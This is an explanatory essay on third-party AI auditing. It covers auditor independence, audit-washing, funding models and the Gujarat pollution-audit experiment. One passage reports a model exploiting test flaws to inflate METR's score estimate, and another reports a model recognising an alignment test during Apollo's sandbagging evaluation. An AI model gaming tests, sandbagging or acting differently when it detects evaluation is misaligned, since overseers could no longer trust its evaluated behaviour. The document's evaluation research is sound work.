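Members of the Frontier Model Forum use outsiders to confirm internal results, test safety claims with different methods, and supply expertise they lack. They want assessors who know the subject, such as biologists for tests related to biological weapons, and who can keep information secure and make recommendations the developer can use. They find reviews of test design most valuable early, when the design can still change. For example, a reviewer might notice that a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon really measures general knowledge of microbiology.

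The Frontier Model Forum says that developers should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. This conflicts with the model audit that Mökander and colleagues propose, in which the auditor examines the training data. The Forum also describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals mostly with technical mistakes. An AI agent's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after an error. It also depends on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) the agent may use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent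 and was still rising. An outside evaluator with a poor harness or a low token limit could therefore conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that it has.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded cases where the model had exploited flaws in the tests. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such checks and to state whether they are measuring what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with other models.

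One of its examples is a good argument for collaboration. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly. OpenAI had also given Apollo the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, and in 52 per cent of the samples these contained signs that the model recognised an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had less reason to doubt the reassuring result.

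### What audit reports leave out

Developers' advice includes less about the auditor. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose six fields that every evaluation report should cover, and they ask auditors to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, most of them by the systems' developers, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The table shows their results beside the details OpenAI recommends for reports on AI agents.

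| Field | What the report should disclose | Average score (0–2) | In OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Expertise and background | 0.75 | No |
| Subject | System version, purpose of the test, changes that would make the result out of date | 1.25 | Mostly |
| Method | Set-up, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 | Yes |
| Access and resources | Level of access, time, computing power | 0.35 | Partly |
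| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, conflicts of interest, contract limits | 0.15 | No |
| Review | Who checked the work, how to send corrections | 1.10 | No |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on integrity, and it mostly concerned people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the auditors. None stated what changes would make its results out of date. Staufer and colleagues measured what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests, and a lot of variation is lost on a three-point scale. Their results still suggest that technical procedure can improve while readers learn almost nothing about the relationship between auditor and auditee. OpenAI's list has the same gap. Its playbook also sets aside how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

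### What the view predicts

If procedure matters most, auditors who follow the same procedure should reach similar verdicts on the same system, and companies should accept more of their findings. Auditors who get help from the developer should find faults that equally skilled auditors without help miss. The view would be weaker if companies learned to pass a published procedure without improving their systems. Lam and colleagues recognise that a company could use their criteria to game an audit, though they don't consider it an immediate concern.

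Early review should leave fewer faults for later auditors to find, so its benefits are easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the systems had 100 serious faults, and companies fixed 15 after the audit, leaving 85. Suppose reviewers had removed 20 faults during design. With the same rates of detection, reporting and repair, auditors would find 64 of the remaining 80 and report 48, and companies would fix 12. Only 68 faults would remain, but counting repairs after the audit would show a decline from 15 to 12. A fair test has to compare the faults that remain in systems with and without early review.

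### How collaboration can shape the questions

Critics object that a developer who helps with an audit can also influence what the auditor asks. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks capability evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding agent. This probably makes the tests more accurate, since a weak harness can hide dangerous abilities. But OpenAI sells Codex and benefits from high scores. Evaluators can limit this influence by also running their own harness and publishing both sets of results.

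A question that nobody asks is harder to correct for. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out the agents' training, so the researchers could have followed a sound procedure, answered every question correctly and still missed the cause. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge reasonable doubts about how independent a collaborative audit can be, and accept that private auditors who rely on good relations with developers may collude with them. They leave open who should carry out the audits.

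A regulator or standards body could write the questions before the auditor and the company meet. The company could then explain its system and supply evidence without deciding what the auditor looks for. Lam and colleagues require public, standardised criteria for this kind of audit. This approach works for a compliance audit such as New York's. In a risk audit of a frontier model, many of the important questions emerge only during the work, so the auditor also needs the right to widen the scope without the developer's consent.

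## The view that audits mostly reassure

An independent auditor with a sound procedure can still leave people worse off if they trust the report too much. Sceptics of auditing share this worry, but most would keep audits and change what auditors examine or who sets the standards. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) instead think the money and talent now spent on evaluating frontier models would do more good elsewhere.

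### Checking what can be checked

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), made the best-known version of the argument long before AI auditing existed. *The Audit Society* (1997) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE's summary of his research, governance had shifted from direct control to oversight through regulators and organisations' own internal checks. Overseers at that distance needed something to inspect, so organisations adopted numerical performance measures that made them "auditable". Power argues that audits impose their own values in this way, often with harmful, unintended effects.

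The same could happen at a frontier developer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether managers take warnings from safety staff seriously. The auditor can't observe that directly, so they ask for a written policy, the minutes of a safety committee and a count of warnings answered. The company writes the policy and starts counting. A year later every document is in order, and nobody has lied to the auditor. But managers have learned to close warnings quickly, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem, so the company may be no safer.

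*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in Power's earlier book, *The Audit Society*. The book focused on Britain. Its examples tended to be cases where auditing had already had the effects it describes, so they can't show how common those effects are. It also lacked a mechanism to explain why the effects last and change, and a model meant to provide one appeared only some 20 years later. Another difficulty is that Power declined to define "audit". Financial, medical and quality audits may have little in common except the name, and a theory that covers all of them is hard to test.

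Researchers could test the argument on AI by tracking something important that the auditor doesn't measure. If a hiring tool's impact ratio improved after audits began, but the tool still rejected able applicants as often as before, that would support Power's argument. If both improved, or if auditors moved on to harder questions as they gained experience, the argument would be much weaker. Even if Power is right, that doesn't mean audits should stop. Auditors could rely less on the company's paperwork and spend more time testing the system and talking to the people it affects.

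### The expectation gap

Power also writes that the demands on audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities". One result is what accountants call the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they have undertaken to do. When a fraud comes to light, investors often ask why the auditor missed it. The auditor can answer that they undertook to give reasonable assurance that the accounts had no material misstatement, not to find every fraud.

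AI evaluators already face a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to label any system "safe". Someone who reads only that a government institute tested a model before release could easily assume that the institute had declared it safe.

Part of the gap comes from readers who expect more than any auditor could deliver, and clearer reports can reduce that part. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to do this, though a label such as AAL-1 helps only readers who know how much it leaves unverified. The rest of the gap comes from auditors who do less than they reasonably could, and clearer reports won't fix that. Researchers could measure the gap by giving customers and legislators a real audit report and asking what the auditor had checked. If most answered correctly, this criticism would not hold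 for AI audits.

### Audit-washing

A company can also exploit the gap on purpose. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund in 2022, warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak or vaguely defined audit to make a harmful or illegal practice look acceptable.

A lax audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads other people to stop checking. Suppose employers are considering 100 hiring tools, 20 of which are seriously biased. Without audits, employers run their own checks and catch half of the biased tools, so 10 come into use. A lax auditor then fails four of the biased tools and passes everything else. If employers trust the auditor and stop checking, 16 biased tools come into use. If they keep checking, they catch half of those 16, so eight come into use.

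Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that current approaches to auditing AI can be actively harmful. They think internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and that industry-led audits or standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They still favour outside audits if the auditors work to credible standards. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. This is slightly overstated, because a UK government institute also tests frontier models, though it too depends on developers for early access.

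Commercial interests in the audit industry add to the problem of companies' motives. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. Legislators can require an independent audit, but audit firms and standards bodies will heavily influence what auditors do, and they have reason to prefer a service they can sell many times over. The paper treats auditing as permanent but its form as undecided. Raji and colleagues similarly conclude that audits are unlikely to hold companies to account unless someone designs the institutions around them.

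These critics would be wrong if tools that passed existing audits had clearly fewer faults than similar unaudited tools, and if buyers and regulators kept checking the audited tools after they passed. Evidence that some audits are weak wouldn't refute the critics, because they all want better audits.

### A survey of people who audit AI

The best evidence on whether companies treat audits this way comes from auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or was closely related to AI auditing. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to all 189 organisations and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and about 43 to 46 of those answered most of the detailed questions.

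Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. Asked what they needed and didn't have, 43 auditors gave these answers:

| What auditors lacked | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| The auditee's commitment to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before deployment | 53% |
| Power to require changes in engineering practice | 51% |
| Access to reports of harm after deployment | 42% |
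| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Freedom to publish | 37% |
| Access to the people who built or deployed the system | 23% |

The three most common complaints are about what happens after an audit finds a problem, which is consistent with the criticism that some companies want an audit more than they want to fix the problems it finds. Companies may also avoid audits altogether. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, told the researchers that many legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

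Seven per cent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most agreed in principle that auditors should publish at least some documentation, but when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their process, only seven supplied any documents and only four supplied results. Several blamed client confidentiality. The auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field tended to publish, so auditors who do so don't seem to lose their colleagues' respect.

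The survey also gives Power some support. About 77 per cent of auditors assessed a system's accuracy and fairness on data, while 51 per cent assessed whether people could report harm or appeal. Fewer than 40 per cent looked at whistleblower protection. However, the survey covers only one point in time, and Power's claim is about how audits change.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of auditors who had seen at least one recommendation go unheeded, and it would include an auditor whose clients carried out 99 of 100 recommendations. The figures come from a few dozen people, only 11 of whom had worked as third-party auditors in the narrow sense of having no contract with the auditee. Most respondents were American, and they answered before New York's hiring law took effect and before outside testing of frontier models became common.

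Ninety-five per cent of respondents still wanted the law to require audits, either for all AI systems or for high-stakes ones. But the respondents as a group ranked accrediting auditors and certifying systems among the least important of 13 possible measures. O'Sullivan worried that a legal duty would attract a rush of dishonest firms. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, feared that legislators would define an audit too narrowly.

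### The burden of proof

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that even an honest, thorough evaluator may leave the burden of proof in the wrong place. At present, a frontier developer may train and release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. In 2023 leading AI experts warned that the technology could cause human extinction, yet they disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given this disagreement, the campaigners think developers should have to prove their work safe before continuing. They say evaluators have instead accepted the current rule and taken on the job of finding proof of danger, often at the expense of taxpayers or charities.

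Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability at 30 per cent, and an evaluator's test would detect the ability 60 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If the test detects nothing, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. After this same evaluation, the developer can release the model if the rules allow release until someone proves danger, but not if the developer must show that the chance is below 5 per cent.

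The campaigners add that evaluators planned for laws that would require outside audits and force companies to act on bad results, but that few such laws exist. Evaluators rely on developers for access and often share staff and friends with them. METR's chief executive has said that its early work, done under non-disclosure agreements, was not meaningful oversight. The campaigners would rather fund people to tell legislators and the public about the risk of extinction.

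Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can't easily require tests that nobody knows how to run. Evaluators make it easier to pass a strict law later by developing the methods and training the people. In many legal systems an activity is lawful until legislators restrict it, so the burden of proof was already on the public before evaluators arrived. Medicine followed a similar path. In 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry, the US Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that their products were effective, not only safe.

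Recent laws give the defenders some support. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). But an audit requirement doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof. The paper also describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, an uncertain result would favour the developer.

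The reply is strongest as a defence of auditing in general, since an audit could require the developer to present evidence of safety for the auditor to check, rather than require the auditor to prove danger. The EU similarly requires certain high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on sale. The objection is harder to answer for voluntary testing, where a developer can release the model whatever the evaluator concludes.

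Some of this dispute can be tested with evidence. The campaigners would be wrong about the effects of evaluation if evaluators' findings had delayed or restricted releases, or had helped legislators pass binding limits. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the public record of how companies respond. Whether developers *should* have to prove safety first is a moral and political question that data on company responses can't settle.

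### Whose harms auditors look for

Other critics think evaluators of frontier models focus too much on catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its first example is New York's hiring law, which it describes as too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

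Kalkar and colleagues argue this more fully. The same model may draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and only the second use may need an independent assessment. An auditor who tests only the model can't tell the two uses apart. Kalkar and colleagues would have auditors state which version, setting and group of users a finding covers, and not let a company apply the finding to any other.

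Auditors of deployed systems also need information from both the developer, which knows how the system was built, and the organisation using it, which holds the complaints and any records of what happened to people. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time, which hindered later audits.

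Of the eight American laws and bills they list, three set out regular audits of frontier developers or their models, and all three focus on catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot scheme covers whole AI systems but is voluntary, and it lets companies use a passing result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The audit could therefore help a company in court against someone its system has harmed, which is close to what the Center for Democracy and Technology fears. The list covers only measures related to independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. It leaves out New York's hiring law, so it understates how much attention legislators have given to everyday harms.

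Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' backgrounds add to the problem. They quote the Center for Democracy and Technology, which warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and frontier company staff know the same people and think about risk in similar ways. The campaigners for a ban make almost the same complaint about social ties but conclude that evaluators say too little about extinction. A shared background could produce either fault, so we can't tell from the ties alone which risks evaluators are neglecting.

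There is a reasonable case for putting catastrophic risks first. Existing law gives job applicants some recourse against discrimination, but no court could undo a disaster that killed thousands of people. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree, since they want the choice of which systems need an independent assessment to depend partly on how severe and reversible the harm would be, and on how well existing regulators can do the job. They also have an interest in a wider remit, as some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI in use.

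Their complaint about neglect can be checked by comparing where auditors spend their time with where people report harm. The critics would be wrong if audits of deployed systems grew alongside those of frontier models, or if model audits regularly caught the faults that later hurt applicants, patients and benefit claimants. Few people could make that comparison today. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 35 per cent of auditors either didn't know of harm reporting or left it out of their audits.

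## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor

If independence matters most, auditors should report more truthfully once the auditee no longer chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on factory pollution that tested this prediction. Working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers changed how about half of 473 factories got their auditors and compared them with the rest over two years.

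### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's high-polluting factories have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to both the factory and the regulator. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditing. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed false reports could lose their certificates.

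These rules did little good. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the samples. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

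The researchers changed four things at the treatment factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work with a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks, visiting unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

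Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the permitted level, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

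At the treatment factories, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Auditors still shaded some results, putting 39 per cent of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment factory than at a control factory. The improvement therefore didn't depend on better auditors replacing worse ones.

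About six months after the last audits, the treatment factories also polluted less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the overall estimate by almost half, because a few comparison factories polluted very heavily. However, Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

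The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits reduced harm where factories expected the regulator to act on them, and a frontier developer that receives an unwelcome report rarely faces a comparable threat. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

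### Which change did the work

The treatment factories got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the pool, the back-checks or the accuracy pay. The researchers had too few factories to test each change alone.

Accuracy pay and back-checks may both have helped. Reported pollution at treatment factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, with no similar rise elsewhere. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. But the researchers didn't randomise either of these differences, so something else may have caused them. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, because audit firms that worked in both groups had the extra income whichever factory they were visiting, and still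 reported differently in each group.

An invented example shows why the elements may depend on one another. Suppose an auditor knows of a serious fault in a hiring tool. Reporting it carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the client and $500,000 in future fees, an expected cost of $200,000. Hiding it carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost $1 million in penalties and lost reputation, an expected cost of $50,000. Hiding the fault therefore has an expected cost $150,000 lower than reporting it.

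Either random assignment or back-checks seems to be enough to make honesty cheaper than leniency for the auditor. Under random assignment, the client could no longer drop the auditor, so honesty would cost nothing, while leniency would still cost 50. If back-checks raised the chance of exposure to 30 per cent, leniency would cost 300 and honesty 200.

So far, though, the auditor already knows about the fault. Suppose instead that the auditor has to run a real test to find it, which costs 100 more than copying the client's own figures.

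| Arrangement | Cost of leniency | Cost of honesty, fault already known | Cost of honesty, real test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, few checks | 50 | 200 | 300 |
| Random assignment only | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Back-checks only | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Both | 300 | 0 | 100 |

With the cost of testing included, leniency is again more profitable than honesty under random assignment alone, and the two are equally profitable under back-checks alone. Honesty is clearly more profitable only when the reforms are combined. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument without these numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If auditors got higher fees but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of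 the audit.

The example also depends on auditors having something to lose. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificate, but most AI auditors don't have one. California has started to change this with a law, passed in September 2026, that lets organisations earn a state designation as AI verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues note that a companion bill requires AI auditors to register by 2029, but that developers don't have to use a designated verifier.

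Much of the bias in Gujarat evidently responded to incentives, since the same firms reported very differently at two groups of factories in the same season. But some leniency is unintentional. The psychologist Max Bazerman and co-authors have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. Bias may be harder to shift when auditors spend months making judgements alongside a company's staff than when they read a pollution meter.

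### Car inspectors, factory auditors and bond raters

Evidence from vehicle emissions testing helps somewhat in separating the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers choose the facility and pay for the test. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers paid at every facility but could go elsewhere more easily at some than at others, so payment alone can't explain the difference.

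New facilities also used leniency to win business. Proposals to increase the number of AI auditors quickly would relieve a real shortage, but if companies keep choosing among auditors, competition could make each one more lenient. The risk is greatest where auditors can't compete on price, as with the emissions tests.

Payment seems to matter in audits of working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training or experience. The study therefore gives some support both to people who put skill first and to those who put independence first. However, nobody repeated the audits to check the results. Factories that pay for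 their own audits may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe, so part of the gap may be because those factories had fewer violations.

Bond ratings allow a cleaner comparison. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but after the switch they rose until the two no longer differed. The rise was confined to bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, because the expected fees were higher or the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The comparison shows that S&P's ratings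 moved in favour of issuers once issuers paid for them, but not which agency's ratings were more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues cite later research with similar findings. One study compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Kalkar and colleagues describe how the issuer-paid arrangement failed before the 2008 financial crisis. As in Gujarat, choice and payment reinforced each other, since a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

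The three market studies found effects in the same direction, but none was randomised. Together with the Gujarat study, they make it hard to believe that professional standards alone keep auditors truthful when clients can shop around. They provide less evidence on Brundage's proposal that auditees should pay auditors but not select them. The emissions tests suggest that removing choice would help. The bond ratings suggest that payment can also matter, but the issuers who began paying S&P could also give or withhold future business, so the study doesn't show what would happen if issuers paid and someone else assigned the agency.

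### Who pays for evaluations of frontier models

Developers carry out and pay for most published evaluations of their own frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who carried out and who funded 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their other funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

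This map is limited as evidence of bias because it covers only the evaluations that developers chose to cite and the funding that someone disclosed. It also can't show whether evaluators paid by developers were more lenient than others, because that would require repeating their tests. In Gujarat, the researchers didn't know how much auditors had misreported their readings until back-checks repeated the measurements.

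New laws don't necessarily change who chooses the auditor. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law on yearly audits requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer hires its own auditor. That is close to the Gujarat system before the experiment, though the Illinois law could work better if developers and auditors faced closer scrutiny.

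The largest known payment arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic also concedes in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

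Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. The lack of such funding is a reasonable excuse for a temporary arrangement. The excuse would weaken if Anthropic helped set up a pool and then kept paying Accenture directly, or if a pool existed and Anthropic declined to use it.

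Accenture would also still be Anthropic's customer under a pool. Stanciuc notes that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Beyond any effect on the evaluation fees, an adverse report could therefore harm Accenture's relationship with a major supplier and cast doubt on a tool it uses widely. But Accenture has many other clients, and it could lose business from them if it became known that it had failed to report a serious fault. Which pressure is stronger will depend partly on whether anyone can check its findings. Kalkar and colleagues report existing tensions over whether embedded evaluators may publish their findings.

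### Government testers

Public money frees an auditor from having to please a paying client, but the people who control the budget may have their own interests. The United States has a small testing centre in its Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October 2026 report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two directors to help manage the centre.

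According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House arrangement was informal. By November the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). None of these reports shows that anyone changed a finding to suit the president. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, and closer management could be a response to them. But outsiders can't check research the centre doesn't publish, so they would have trouble detecting any political pressure.

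Private auditors could face the same problem. A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would make the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main licensor of independent verification organisations. Another bill, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license them. Under either bill, an auditor with no financial tie to any developer could still lose its licence if it displeased officials who wanted a particular model released or blocked. A fixed term for the centre's director, published reasons for licensing decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that risk more directly than changing who pays the auditor.

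### Levies, insurers, regulators and donors

Every payer has some interest in the result. The alternatives to direct payment differ in what the payer wants and how easily it can withdraw the money.

| Payer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | No single company can withdraw the money | Whoever awards the work becomes powerful |
| Insurer | Loses money if the auditor misses an insured fault | Has little stake in harm beyond the policy |
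| Company, on a regulator's order | The company can't refuse an audit | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Government budget | Needs no paying client | Officials can apply political pressure |
| Philanthropy | Usually sells nothing that depends on a pass | Few donors, and grants that end |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy, the option closest to the Gujarat pool. Companies would pay compulsory fees in advance to a fund administrator, who would select and pay the auditor. A company could object to an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat testing, which neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto. The general idea is familiar, as American drug makers have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. American public companies also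 pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, but this is only a partial precedent because each company still hires its own auditor.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the proposed fund would not pay auditors a bonus for accuracy. A careful auditor and a careless one could earn the same fee for an audit, although later quality reviews would affect who got the next assignment. The fund would pay auditors for reaching milestones if they were qualified and followed an approved plan. It would not pay more for finding more faults, which sensibly removes a reason to exaggerate. The Gujarat experiment offers tentative evidence that rewarding accuracy directly helps, and the fund could add such a reward by comparing auditors' reports with its repeat tests.

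Voluntary funding pools are easier to start but weaker. Meta set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content moderation, with an initial $130 million in an irrevocable trust. Separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. That protects individual members, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Tech Policy Press' plan proposes a common fund because philanthropic support is too small and unpredictable. If contributions were voluntary, that fund would also depend on the industry's goodwill.

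An insurer has a more direct reason to want the truth, because it may have to pay for a fault that the auditor misses. But it has no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $100 million and a failure causes $2 billion in damage, the insurer bears only 5 per cent of the loss. Some harms never become claims, such as those to job applicants who don't know that a biased tool rejected them. Insurers also need to know what they are covering. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

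Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person" at the firm's expense. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer. When the authority does, the arrangement closely resembles Brundage's rule that the audited company pays the auditor but doesn't choose it. Comparing the findings of reviewers appointed in each way could help show whether it matters who chooses, though the authority may reserve its own appointments for the most troubled firms, which would bias the comparison.

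Private donors already fund some of the work that regulators rely on. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force on AI manipulation, whose tests were meant for the European Union's AI Office. Such grants let a regulator obtain tests that its own budget may not cover, but they also give donors influence over which risks it can measure first.

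Few donors fund AI safety work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online newsletter, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of all recorded funding. The estimate covers research in general, not only evaluation, and Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders. A grant still has an advantage over free computing credits from a developer or cloud company. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control during the grant, whereas a provider may be able to withdraw credits at its discretion. But when the grant comes up for renewal, the evaluator has to think about what the donor wants to hear.

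Drawing money from more than one source could limit these weaknesses. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the funders. The two funders often want different answers, so an institute that favoured one would risk losing the other's money. An AI fund could combine a levy with public money, as long as neither companies nor ministers chose the auditors.

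An auditor assigned at random and paid from a levy could still end up running a test that the auditee had designed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by outsiders on grants and by AI companies. Who designed the test mattered less in Gujarat because the law already specified the pollutants and their limits.

### A trial for AI

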